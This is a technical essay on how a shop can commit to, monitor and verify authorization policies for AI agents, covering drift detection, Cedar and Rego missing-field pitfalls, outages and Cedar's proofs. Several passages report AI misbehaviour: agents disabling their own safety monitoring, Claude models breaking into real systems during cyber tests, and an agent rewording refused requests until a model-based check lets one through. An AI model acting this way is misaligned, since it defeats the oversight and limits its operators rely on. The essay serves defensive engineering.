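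A token sets only a minimum freshness for permissions, so a check may not use the latest ones. If, at 10:00, the shop withdraws a manager's right to approve refunds, a refund request with a token from 10:05 can't pass on the old permissions, but one with a token from 9:55 might. This risk is acceptable for rereading an old document. For payments, the shop should check the latest permissions each time, as Zanzibar does before it authorizes a change to content, even though this is slower.

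### Agents at work during the change

An AI agent may read the policy, work for several minutes and propose a refund after the policy has changed. *When AI Agents Commit* offers two ways to handle this.

The strict option aborts if anything the agent was shown has changed, including the policy, even when the new policy would allow the refund. It guarantees that there was a moment when the action was allowed and everything the agent had been shown still held. The compatible option looks up the current policy and facts and keeps them fixed while it checks the proposed refund against them. It guarantees only that the refund is allowed now. For example, suppose the agent offered a customer $250 because the old policy recommended generous compensation. The refund would pass this check if the new policy permits $250, even if it no longer recommends it.

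The paper compares the two options using simulated purchasing agents. When changes affected 20% of transactions, the strict option committed 80.1% of all transactions, about the share that the changes did not affect. The compatible option committed 92.8%, because 63.8% of the affected transactions were still acceptable under the current rules. Neither option committed an invalid action. The changes were artificial, so these figures are weak evidence of how much work the compatible option would save in a real company, where some policy changes affect almost no pending actions and others rule out most of them.

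The compatible option is enough for the claim E(Pₜ, a, s) = allow, and I expect most organizations to prefer it for simple limits.

The strict option makes more sense where the policy also guides the agent's choices. The strict option aborts the $400 refund from 11:59 because the limit has changed, and the compatible option refuses it because $400 is over the new limit.

An auditor has to know which policy applied to each decision. In *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), each decision record includes the hash of the policy set then in force. The auditor can rerun an old request under the old policy, so a $400 refund from Monday doesn't look like a violation after the limit drops below $400 on Tuesday. This works only if the shop keeps every old policy.

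Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also suggest testing a new policy before activating it. The new rules can run in shadow mode, where their decisions have no effect. The shop can also run stored cases through both versions and list those that the new version would newly allow, refuse or send to a person. The list would expose the misspelled Cedar rule described earlier, because large refunds without approval would appear as newly allowed. The paper doesn't measure how many mistakes this catches. The comparison also tests only complete versions, so it can miss errors caused by mixing rules from both. In the front desk example, both policies stop the $620 refund, so the list shows no difference, but a mixture of the two still allows it.

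The paper tests the system on synthetic cases without the controls that tie decisions to policy versions. The system then wrongly allowed 6.65% of actions, compared with none when all its controls were on. The benchmark's attacks included requests for an older policy, but no attack succeeded even without these controls. The wrong decisions therefore came from ordinary policy changes, and the test doesn't show that these controls prevent a downgrade to an older policy.

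### The same rules with different data

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. Its customers can write rules that use a bot score, a machine-learning model's estimate of whether a request comes from a program or a person. The model relies on a file that lists the features it uses. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 features, far above the 60 or so in normal use, and the new file exceeded it. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the company's newer proxy software returned errors to visitors, while the older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. As a result, customers with rules that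 block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors.

These customers hadn't changed their rules, so a hash of P would have matched all day even though the facts s′ had become wrong. The older software blocked too much because a score of zero marks a request as a bot. The same fault could have the opposite effect at the shop. If its policy refuses refunds to customers with a fraud score above 80, setting every score to zero would let them all through.

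The shop could include its data in the published hash, but the hash would then change every few minutes and customers would learn little from it. It would be better for the shop to put the data's version in the decision record, where an auditor can use it to reconstruct a decision.

Mixed versions also made the outage harder to diagnose. Cloudflare was rolling out the database change gradually, so every five minutes the query produced a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database ran it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Errors began at 11:28. The engineers stopped new files at 14:24 and restored an earlier one, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

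### Fast updates and staged ones

Cloudflare had a good reason to send the file everywhere at once, because attackers change their methods quickly and an old file detects fewer of their bots. A staged rollout, which starts with a few machines, limits the damage from a bad version but delays the new version's fixes on the other machines.

A short delay can be a reasonable compromise. An automated test detected the Cloudflare fault at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors. If the company had held each new file on a small part of its network for five minutes, it would probably have caught the bad ones, though its bot defences would have been five minutes older. Checking the file's size before sending it would have been even faster. Prince says that Cloudflare will now treat its own configuration files as carefully as files from users. On December 5, 2025, another rapid change caused a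 second outage by triggering a fault in the code that processes customers' rules.

Updating machines a few at a time prolongs the period when old and new versions run together. If the shop spreads its front desk change over a day, old front desks may send unchecked refunds to new payment services all day. The shop can avoid this by switching requests over gradually instead. The front desk stamps 1% of refunds with the new version, every service applies the stamped version, and the shop raises the share as long as nothing goes wrong.

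How quickly the shop should change the rules also depends on whether it is adding or removing a check. It can add a check quickly, since the worst likely result is that some customers wait for refunds they should have had at once. It should remove a check only after the status reports show that every engine has activated the rules that replace it. If people are already exploiting a hole in the old rules, the shop should cancel requests stamped with the old version and restart them under the new rules, even if that annoys some honest customers.

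Prince also plans more global kill switches, which let engineers turn off a faulty feature across the whole network. A switch that turns off the shop's approval check would either let every refund through or block them all, depending on how the gateway treats a missing answer. The published policy should state which happens and who may use the switch.

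## How does a running system drift from its declared configuration?

A system can also end up with the wrong rules even when nobody replaces them. Suppose 36 of the shop's 40 servers adopted the new $300 refund limit, but four were offline that night and came back with the old limit of $500. Until someone notices, those four will pay $400 refunds without approval, although the published policy and its hash are correct. Engineers call this configuration drift, a growing difference between the configuration on record and the one in force.

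Besides the policy file, the configuration covers which tools the agent can call, which model it runs on, which network addresses it can reach, and what the gateway does if the policy engine doesn't respond. If the policy file drifts, the engine's rules are no longer P. Drift in the other settings can break the other conditions, for example by opening a route to the payment service that bypasses the gateway.

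### Where drift comes from

Many cases start with a manual override. During an outage, for example, an engineer raises the refund limit on one server so that waiting customers get their money, then forgets to lower it. Incomplete rollouts are another common cause. Old and new versions normally run side by side during an update, but the mismatch becomes drift if the rollout ends with some machines still on the old version.

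Drift is harder to spot when an upgrade changes a default. Suppose the shop's configuration file doesn't specify what the gateway should do if the engine takes too long to answer. The old gateway software refuses the refund, but the new version lets it through. The upgrade leaves the shop's file and its hash unchanged, yet refunds now go through unchecked when the engine is too slow. The shop can prevent this by writing every important setting into the file, even where the default is already right.

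An update can also restore instructions that a company thought it had retired. On the night of July 7, 2025, xAI changed code upstream of Grok's account on X, which brought back deprecated instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation and reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

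According to xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the company found the cause by running ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones matter. It traced the problem to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". By xAI's account, the lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views users had expressed in a thread, including hate speech. Comparing the full instructions from before and after the update would have revealed the added lines immediately, though xAI would still have needed experiments to learn which ones caused the harm.

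xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts after the incident in May. But comparing a published prompt with the matching file on the server can miss a fault like the one in July, because other code may add instructions later. The comparison has to use the complete text that reaches the model.

Small faults can also build up until nobody knows the true state of the system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in some training runs. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach models to hide their reasoning. It traced the accidental training to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time. In April 2026 it froze changes for about a month to its production training environments, the simulated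 tasks on which its models practise. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included misconfiguration, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review. A freeze lets engineers repair a system without it changing as they work, but a company couldn't stop changes for a month very often.

### Comparing the record with the system

To detect drift, a program repeatedly collects the settings in force, compares them with the declared ones and reports any difference. The operator has to decide which settings to collect, where to read them and how often.

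OpenClaw, the AI agent discussed earlier, includes such a program. The operator writes a policy file that sets requirements for the installation, such as a ban on the agent running commands. OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state* describes the evidence that each check collects, which in its example includes the messaging channels, the model in use, the tools the agent may not call, and whether the gateway accepts connections from other machines. Each entry includes the configuration path or file it came from.

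OpenClaw then hashes the policy file, the evidence and the list of problems it found. It combines these three hashes with the overall result (clean or not) into an "attestation hash". Despite the name, this is an ordinary hash and involves no remote attestation.

If the check finds no problems, the operator records the policy hash and the attestation hash as the accepted values. `openclaw policy watch` repeats the check, every two seconds by default, and reports when the evidence no longer matches the accepted attestation hash. The two hashes help the operator find the cause, because an edit to the policy changes both, while an edit to a setting usually changes only the attestation hash.

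The watcher reports harmless changes as well as violations. If the operator switches the agent to another permitted model, the check still finds no problems, but the evidence changes, which changes the hash. Some upgrades add new kinds of evidence, so the hash changes even if every setting stays the same. OpenClaw tells operators to review the new evidence before they accept the new hash.

An operator who accepts harmless changes after every upgrade may stop reading carefully and accept a real fault along with them. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

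### What a watcher can miss

A watcher that polls every two seconds has a 25% chance of detecting a half-second change, assuming the change comes at a random moment and each check is instantaneous. In general, the chance is d/T for a change lasting d seconds and a polling interval of T seconds, as long as d is less than T. If the same half-second fault occurs ten times at random, the watcher will detect it at least once with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. An attacker who knows when the watcher polls can avoid detection every time by fitting each change between checks.

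Polling more often narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The shop could also log every change to its settings as it happens, which would catch even the briefest changes, provided nobody can bypass the log.

Longer changes can also do damage before the next poll. If a gateway uses the policy to approve or block actions, OpenClaw recommends that it record the attestation hash from the last clean check. The hash doesn't include the time of the check, so that the same state always gives the same hash. The gateway should therefore record the time too, so that an auditor can tell an action taken one second after a clean check from one taken a week later.

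The file the watcher checks may also differ from the settings the gateway is using. Suppose the shop's gateway reads its configuration file only when it starts. An engineer raises the limit to $5,000, restarts the gateway, and later restores the file without restarting again. The watcher clears its alarm once the file is restored, but the gateway still has the $5,000 limit in memory. OpenClaw's evidence refers to configuration paths and files, so a matching hash doesn't by itself show that every running process has loaded those settings. To check that, the shop has to query the running gateway or send it a test refund.

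Someone who changes a setting can avoid detection by also changing its accepted hash or by switching off the watcher. The agent itself may be able to do this. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The shop should keep the watcher and the accepted hashes on a machine that the agent can't write to.

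### Declared oversight and actual oversight

*KYA* ("Know Your Agents"; Quadri, 2026) presents open-source software that checks each AI agent's definition for drift. The software hashes a fixed list of fields, including the system prompt, the model, the permitted and forbidden tools, the access level, and the kind of human oversight. It leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details, so the hash stays the same from one run to the next. Publishing the list lets auditors see what the check covers, but the paper counts 18 fields and lists 19, so auditors would have to look at the code to recompute the hash.

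The software first puts the fields into a standard format, so that their order and spacing don't affect the hash. It then hashes them and compares the result with the hash of the approved definition. If the hashes differ, it retrieves the approved definition and compares the two definitions field by field. The operator learns, for example, that someone changed the system prompt and one of the tools. The software keeps every version because a hash alone can't show which fields changed.

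Each stored version records when the change reportedly happened and when the database received it. A long gap between the two times can reveal a delay or a backdated entry.

Quadri lists several kinds of drift that the hash can't detect. The company that supplies the model may update it, a tool may start to return different data, or someone may change the documents that the agent searches. In each case, the agent's definition stays the same while its behavior changes.

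The definition can also stay the same while people stop supervising the agent. For each run, KYA records both the declared and the actual kind of oversight. Quadri gives the hypothetical example of an agent defined as a "hybrid" of human and autonomous operation that runs autonomously 90% of the time. The definition's hash would match on every run, so the problem would show only in the record of actual oversight.

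If 90% of the shop's refunds are below the $300 limit, an agent that pays those without approval and sends the rest to a manager is following the policy exactly. The shop should therefore look only at refunds that require approval. If the agent paid even one of those on its own, it broke the rule.

### Finding outdated servers with test requests

The shop can query each of its 40 servers directly, so it doesn't need to sample them. An outside inspector usually can't choose which server answers, but can send test requests and look at the results.

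Suppose one server in ten still has the old rules and each test request, or probe, goes to a random server. A single probe misses the outdated servers with probability 0.9, and n independent probes all miss them with probability 0.9^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − 0.9^n

With 44 probes, this comes to 99%. Smaller amounts of drift take many more:

| Share of servers with old rules | Probes for a 90% chance | Probes for a 99% chance |
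|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 44 |
| 1 in 40 | 91 | 182 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 459 |

If 44 probes find no outdated servers, the inspector has good evidence that fewer than one server in ten is out of date, but can't conclude that all are up to date. If one server in 100 had the old rules, 44 probes would find it only about 36% of the time.

The calculation assumes that every probe is equally likely to reach any server, regardless of where earlier probes went. Many websites keep each customer on the same server for a while. If all 44 probes come from one account during that time, they have the same 10% chance of finding an outdated server as a single probe. The inspector would need to use separate accounts or sessions, and perhaps separate locations if different servers handle different regions. The number of probes needed also depends on the share of requests that outdated servers receive,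 which can be smaller than their share of the fleet. If the four outdated servers handle only 2% of requests, the inspector needs 228 probes for a 99% chance of reaching one.

The calculation also holds only if every probe that reaches an outdated server reveals the old rules. A request for a $400 refund without approval does, because the old limit allows it and the new one doesn't. A $200 refund passes under both limits and a $600 refund fails under both, so neither reveals the difference. An inspector who doesn't know the old rules has to try a range of requests. If only half of the probes that reach an outdated server reveal the difference, the chance of detecting the old rules with n probes falls to 1 − 0.95^n, and the inspector needs 90 probes instead of 44.

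Probing works only if the operator treats probes like any other request. A dishonest operator who recognized them could send them all to up-to-date servers. Tests by outsiders to detect a substituted model have the same problem.

### A declaration that was false from the start

A drift detector flags departures from an accepted state, so it can't catch an error that was already in that state. This is roughly what happened in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models try to break into practice systems. The test machines were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations.

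Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. Neither company noticed it until Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January, which the first review of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

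A watcher like OpenClaw's might not have helped here. If someone had recorded the machines' settings as the accepted state while the connection was open, the hash would have matched at every poll. The sentence in the instructions was part of the declared configuration, but it didn't control the network.

A direct test would have been more likely to reveal the problem. Before each evaluation, a program on the test machine could try to reach an outside address. A successful connection would prove the declaration false. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the declaration was true, because another route might still be open. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the tests, and monitoring the logs live during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

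Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. Live monitoring is still necessary because the configuration could change afterward. The company also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the claim is false and may lead a model to treat a real website as part of the simulation. The instruction still applies, although the model may not follow it.

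## Can the policy engine misread the policy?

Suppose all 40 of the shop's servers now hold the right policy file. Matching hashes show that the file is identical on every server, but its effect also depends on the program that reads it.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a guide to common mistakes in Cedar policies, gives an example of a policy meant to let people access things they own unless those things are restricted. Its condition has the form "if owner then true else false, and not restricted". Many readers would apply "not restricted" to everyone, but Cedar applies it only to the "else" part, so owners can access restricted things too.

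In Rego, the language that Open Policy Agent reads, the meaning of one file can depend on another. Suppose a rule uses `i` as a temporary variable without declaring it, and someone later adds a rule named `i` to the same package, perhaps in a different folder. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* warns that this can change the first rule's results, even though that rule's file and hash stay the same. The shop therefore has to hash every file that the engine loads, as when signing a bundle.

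A later version of the engine could also give a different answer to the same request under the same policy. Cedar 4.11.0 skips policies that cause errors, but according to a comment in its source code, the developers debated alternatives and left room to add them.

The claim E(P, a, s) = allow has a definite meaning only if the shop declares E as well as P. The shop should publish the engine's name, version and settings next to the policy hash. The engine may also have bugs that make it violate its documented rules, and the next section covers ways to find them before deployment.

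### A refund request with a missing field

The shop could write its refund rule in Rego like this:

```
deny if {
    input.amount > 500
    not input.approved
}

allow if not deny
```

The engine denies a refund if both lines in the braces are true, and the last line allows every refund that the engine doesn't deny. In Cedar, it could use the permit and forbid rules from the earlier example, this time with the amount field spelled correctly:

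```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 }
unless { context.approved };
```

Suppose the payment service renames the field `amount` to `total` and nobody updates the gateway, so the engine receives a request with no amount. In Rego, an expression that refers to an undefined value is undefined. `deny` then has no value, `not deny` is true, and the engine allows the refund without reporting an error. In Cedar, the missing amount disables the forbid rule just as the misspelled field did, so the general permission applies.

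The approval field can also be missing, for example, if a gateway adds `approved` to the request only after a manager has acted, instead of sending "false" until then. One Cloud Please describes this mistake in a policy that forbids connections to an administrative system unless they come from a special network. The software omits the network field for all other connections, so the forbid rule fails with an error on the connections it should block.

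The Rego rule above handles a missing approval correctly, because `not input.approved` is true when the field doesn't exist. But if the author writes `input.approved != true`, which looks equivalent, the comparison is undefined and the refund goes through. The three versions compare as follows:

| What the gateway sends | Rego with `not` | Rego with `!=` | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $620, approval "false" | Refused | Refused | Refused |
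| $620, no approval field | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| No amount, approval "false" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A missing field is a fault in the facts, but the engine blocks or allows a refund depending on how it treats missing values.

A missing field can disable a rule even when the decision doesn't depend on that field. For example, a Rego deny rule can return a message for the user, such as "Alice's location is not on the list". If the rule builds the message with the older `sprintf` function and the request has no username, the whole rule produces no result. Open Policy Agent recommends a newer way of writing messages, which prints "undefined" in place of the name and keeps the rule working.

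The format and units of the data matter too. If the gateway sends the amount as the text "620" instead of the number 620, Cedar's comparison with 500 causes an error, and the engine again skips the forbid rule. A type mismatch in an equality test is harder to notice, because Cedar returns "false" without an error. A rule that forbids large refunds when `context.approved == false` would therefore not apply if the gateway sent the text "false". If the policy's limit is 50000 cents but the gateway sends dollars, the engine treats a $620 refund as $6.20.

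### Ways to write a safer rule

The shop can avoid most of these problems by writing narrower permissions. In Cedar, it could replace the general permission with one rule that permits refunds of up to $500 and another that permits refunds with an approval. If the amount and the approval are both missing, both rules cause errors, no permission applies, and Cedar refuses by default. In Rego, the shop can write the same two permissions and add a line that makes `allow` false unless one of them applies. Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends such a default for requests with missing fields. A default doesn't help in the first Rego example, where the engine allows a refund because `deny` has no value.

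If the shop relies only on narrow permissions, someone may later add a rule that permits senior staff to make any refund, and nothing in the file will override it. A forbid rule would override it, which is why Cedar's documentation recommends such rules as guardrails. The shop can keep the forbid rule and have it first check that both fields exist, refusing the refund if either is missing.

Cedar's validator can catch misspelled fields, and it would also flag a policy that uses an optional field without first checking that the field is present. It compares policies with a schema, the shop's description of its data, but it doesn't check each request. If the schema lists the amount as required and the gateway leaves it out, a policy that passed validation still causes an error. Cedar has separate tools for checking requests, but the application has to call them.

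Some errors get past both checks. Suppose a rule forbids refunds to customers under fraud review, and the gateway omits the customer's record from the request. Cedar's request checks don't confirm that such records exist, so the rule produces an error and the engine skips it. Adding two very large numbers can also cause an error, although the payment company is unlikely to accept a refund that large.

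### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets an action through when it can't complete the check, and fails closed if it stops the action. Cedar skips a rule that produces an error, so it can do either, depending on the rule. Skipping a permit rule can only lead to more refusals, but skipping a forbid rule can let through an action that the rule would have stopped.

Cedar's designers considered refusing every request that causes an error in any policy, but rejected this because adding one faulty policy to an application with 100 working ones might make it refuse everything. Instead, Cedar returns its decision with a list of the policies that caused errors, and the application can decide what to do about them. A gateway that reads only the "allow" decision ignores this list.

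The shop's gateway should treat "allow" with errors as a refusal and pass the refund to a person. That would have stopped the refund in every Cedar case above where a rule caused an error, but not in the case with the text "false" or the case with the wrong units. If a faulty rule affected every refund, the queue would grow quickly, but somebody would notice.

The engine can also refuse one bad request without shutting down. Brooker (2025) argues that software can reasonably crash on an error that is unlikely to hit other machines at the same time. If many machines could hit the error together, or a hostile user could trigger it, Brooker recommends rejecting whatever caused it and continuing. Otherwise, a customer who finds a request that crashes the shop's engine could send it to all 40 servers.

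The safe choice depends on the action. Refusing a refund makes the customer wait, but if the agent's job is to freeze stolen payment cards, refusing to act leaves the thief with a working card.

These choices often sit outside the policy file. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, can ask Cedar for a decision before each tool call. *Cedar Authorization*, from the toolkit's documentation, explains that the toolkit refuses all calls if it can't identify the user. A separate setting in the developer's code, `on_error`, controls what happens when the developer's own functions fail, including the one that adds facts to the request. Changing that setting doesn't change the policy file's hash. The shop would have to publish these settings too, and an auditor would have to test them.

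### CrowdStrike's missing value

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike regularly sends it new detection rules as data, without changing the program. In February 2024, the company added a new kind of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this kind of rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

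The tests missed the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter, the part of the sensor that applies the rules, didn't need to read the missing value. The company's 12 automated test cases and a stress test all passed, and the first rules it sent to customers used the same wildcard.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The validator, a separate program, checked the rules against the definition, which specified 21 values, and approved them. On customers' machines, the interpreter looked for the 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

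CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the interpreter check the length of the list before reading from it. The software that builds the sensor now compares the number of inputs with the definition, which would have exposed the mistake in February. The company also added tests that require a specific value in each field. It began testing every new rule in the interpreter and releasing it in stages.

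The validator and the interpreter relied on different assumptions about the same rules, so the validator's approval was poor evidence of how the interpreter would behave. The shop would make the same mistake if it checked its policy against a schema with an amount field that the live gateway didn't send. Testing the complete path from the agent's request to the engine's response would reveal the mismatch.

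A policy can also contain a fault in a part that tests never reach. One Cloud Please describes a rule that permits logins from a company's main site, or from anywhere by an emergency account, but the field that identifies the emergency account is misspelled. Cedar evaluates the second half of the condition only when the first half is false, so every login from the main site works. The fault appears when the main site is unavailable and somebody needs the emergency account.

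### Cloudflare's untested switch

The Cloudflare outage of December 5, 2025 also came from a missing value. Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. To inspect more of each visitor's request, it was increasing how much of the request its proxy holds in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB. An internal tool for testing new rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers decided to turn it off.

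A rule in the main set ran the test rules, which were in a separate set, through an action called "execute". The engineers disabled that rule with a kill switch, which they had used several times before but never on an "execute" rule. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the proxy correctly skipped the test rules, but a later step still tried to store their results. The object meant to hold those results didn't exist, so the program stopped with an error and visitors received an error page.

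The fault had been in the code for many years. It affected customers who used both the older proxy software and a standard set of Cloudflare's rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers were rolling out the larger memory limit gradually, but the kill switch reached the whole network within seconds. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, until they reversed the change.

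Cloudflare's newer proxy, written in Rust, didn't have the error. Rust's strong type system catches this kind of mistake before the program runs. That makes a crash less likely, but the programmer still has to decide what the program does when there is no result, and may choose to let the request through.

CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's faults caused outages, but neither company reported that they let an action past a rule. The same kind of fault can silently allow an action if the program treats a missing value as "no match" and continues. If CrowdStrike's interpreter had done that, Windows would have kept running, and a rule that needed the 21st value would never have detected an attack. The shop's Rego rule treats a missing amount this way.

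A silent fault can last much longer than a crash. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, but a rule that never applies produces no errors to trigger an alert. The shop can look for such rules by sending test refund requests that should fail, each missing a different field. It can also count how often each rule refuses a request. If a refund limit that normally stops 30 requests a day suddenly stops none, it has probably broken.

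After its two outages, Cloudflare decided to make more of its systems fail open. If a configuration file is damaged, the software will log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services will probably let customers choose to fail closed. For the shop, returning to the last working policy would be much safer than passing refunds unchecked, unless the shop had withdrawn that policy for being too lax.

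### Language features that cause or prevent misreading

In 2024, AWS, which developed Cedar, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to compare Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. OpenFGA, an open-source system inspired by Google's Zanzibar, derives permissions from relationships such as "Bob is an editor of this document". Trail of Bits looked for threats common to policy languages and for language features that reduce them. Another security firm, Doyensec, later extended this work with 27 test cases, described in Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*. Teleport funded the tests, which also cover its own engine.

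Several of the tests concern language features that affect how an engine reads a policy:

- **Undefined values.** Rego failed two tests of whether they can distort a decision, and Cedar passed both.
- **Errors in deny rules.** Rego failed a test of whether deny rules still apply after an error. Doyensec predicts that Cedar would fail it too, which fits Cedar's practice of skipping such rules. OpenFGA and Teleport's engine passed.
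- **Outside information.** A Rego rule can read the clock or call a web service. An auditor who reruns an old request may then get a different answer unless the decision record includes what the clock or the service returned. Rego failed the test for predictable network results, which didn't apply to the other engines.
- **Text patterns.** Regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, can take a very long time on some inputs, so an attacker may be able to stall the engine. Cedar leaves them out for safety. The other three engines failed a test with a limit of 0.05 seconds.

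The test results are weaker evidence than the languages' documented rules. Many entries are predictions, and Teleport discourages using the results to compare engines. The speed tests also look unreliable because Rego failed with 1,000 datasets but passed with 10,000 and 100,000.

Still, the documentation and tests suggest that a policy engine is less likely to misread a smaller language, though such a language can express fewer rules. OpenFGA works well for relationships but poorly for complex logic. Cedar can express the refund limit without network calls or text patterns. I would choose it for the shop, with a gateway that refuses requests on errors.

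### Policies that an AI model interprets

An operator can also write the policy in ordinary language and have an AI model interpret it, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. This suits rules that are hard to reduce to fields and numbers, such as "don't offer compensation to customers who threaten staff". A model may also handle a missing field better, since it can find the amount in the customer's message. But it may guess wrongly, and the shop has no documented rule for predicting what it will do.

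Even the simple refund rule is ambiguous in ordinary language. If a customer asks for two refunds of $300 on one order, the Cedar rule treats them as separate requests and allows both. A model might add them together and request approval. That may be closer to what the shop wants, but the shop can't tell from the policy file which answer the model will give.

The hash of such a policy covers only a small part of what determines the decision. To commit to the engine as well, the shop would have to fix and publish hashes or exact descriptions of:

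- **The weights**, the numbers that the model learned in training. A compressed copy of the same model has different weights and may decide differently.
- **The full prompt**, including any instructions around the policy and the way the software inserts the request.
- **The sampling settings**, which control how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities, and the random seed if there is one.
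- **The rule for reading the answer**, including what happens if the model writes neither "allow" nor "deny" or runs out of space before it decides.

If the model runs on another company's servers, the shop usually can't hash the weights. It can record the model's name, but the supplier may change what runs under that name.

Even with these commitments, the answer may not be repeatable. The software can remove deliberate randomness by always picking the most probable word, but computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its hardware or how many requests it is processing together. If "allow" and "deny" are almost equally probable, a difference this small can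 change the decision. An auditor who wants an exact match needs the same software and hardware set-up as well as the same model.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because most requests are harmless. If 95% of refund requests comply with the policy, a model that allows everything is 95% accurate. The shop needs to know what share of forbidden refunds the model allows, and whether that share changes when someone rewords the request.

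Rewording matters because an agent can try again after a refusal. Suppose the model wrongly allows 2% of forbidden refund requests, independently for each wording. The probability that at least one of 50 wordings gets through is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

The shop could run the model three times on each wording and take the majority answer, which would reduce the error rate per wording from 2% to about 0.12% if the three answers were independent. They often won't be, because a phrase that causes an error once is likely to cause it again. It would be more reliable for the gateway to record refusals by order number and send any further request for that order to a person.

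Another option is to use the model before deployment instead of during each decision. AWS describes a service, AgentCore Policy, in which an administrator states in ordinary language which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. A language model translates this into Cedar. The service checks the result against a schema built from the tools' descriptions, and another program analyzes the policies mathematically for problems. The shop can read the finished Cedar policy, publish its hash and run it without the model.

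The translation can still be wrong. If the model writes "500 or more" where the administrator said "over 500", the policy refers to valid fields and passes validation. Someone has to compare the Cedar text with the original instruction, or test it with a refund of exactly $500.

Some rules need a model's judgment on each request, such as whether a customer has threatened staff. The shop can have the model answer only that question and pass the answer to Cedar as a fact, while ordinary code checks the amount and the approval. If the decision record includes the model's answer, an auditor can rerun the Cedar decision exactly and examine the model's judgment separately. A $620 refund still needs a manager's approval even if the model misjudges the threat.

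## What can be proved about a policy and its engine before deployment?

Before the shop deploys its policy, it can use mathematical proofs to rule out some misreadings. One proof can show that the engine follows the rules of the policy language for every policy and every request. Another can show exactly which requests the shop's policy file allows, so the shop can compare them with the requests it meant to allow.

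For the claim E(P, a, s) = allow, the engine question is whether the running program E′ always gives the same answer as the declared engine E. Cedar's developers can work on this once for everyone who uses the language. The policy question, which only the shop can answer, is whether the shop would approve of every request that E allows under P.

### Cedar's model and its proofs

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar's developers wrote the core of the engine twice. One version, the model, is a short, readable program in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The model defines the correct answer to every request. The other version is the production engine, written in Rust.

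The part of the model that makes the final decision is only a few lines long. It collects the permit and forbid rules that apply to a request, and returns "allow" if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Otherwise it returns "deny". The developers proved this theorem about it:

*For any set of rules, any request and any data, if at least one forbid rule applies, the decision is "deny".*

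The proof of this property covers every possible policy, which testing even a million policies could not do. It takes only a few steps because the theorem follows almost directly from the code. A much harder proof shows that if the validator accepts a policy, the policy never causes a type error on requests and data that fit the schema. This proof is 4,686 lines long and took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. The developers also proved that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision and that the model always finishes.

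The theorem about forbid rules covers only rules that apply, and a rule that causes an error doesn't count as applying. The theorem is therefore still true in the earlier case where a misspelled field lets a $50,000 refund through.

The paper gives these sizes, in lines of code:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | None |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
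| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

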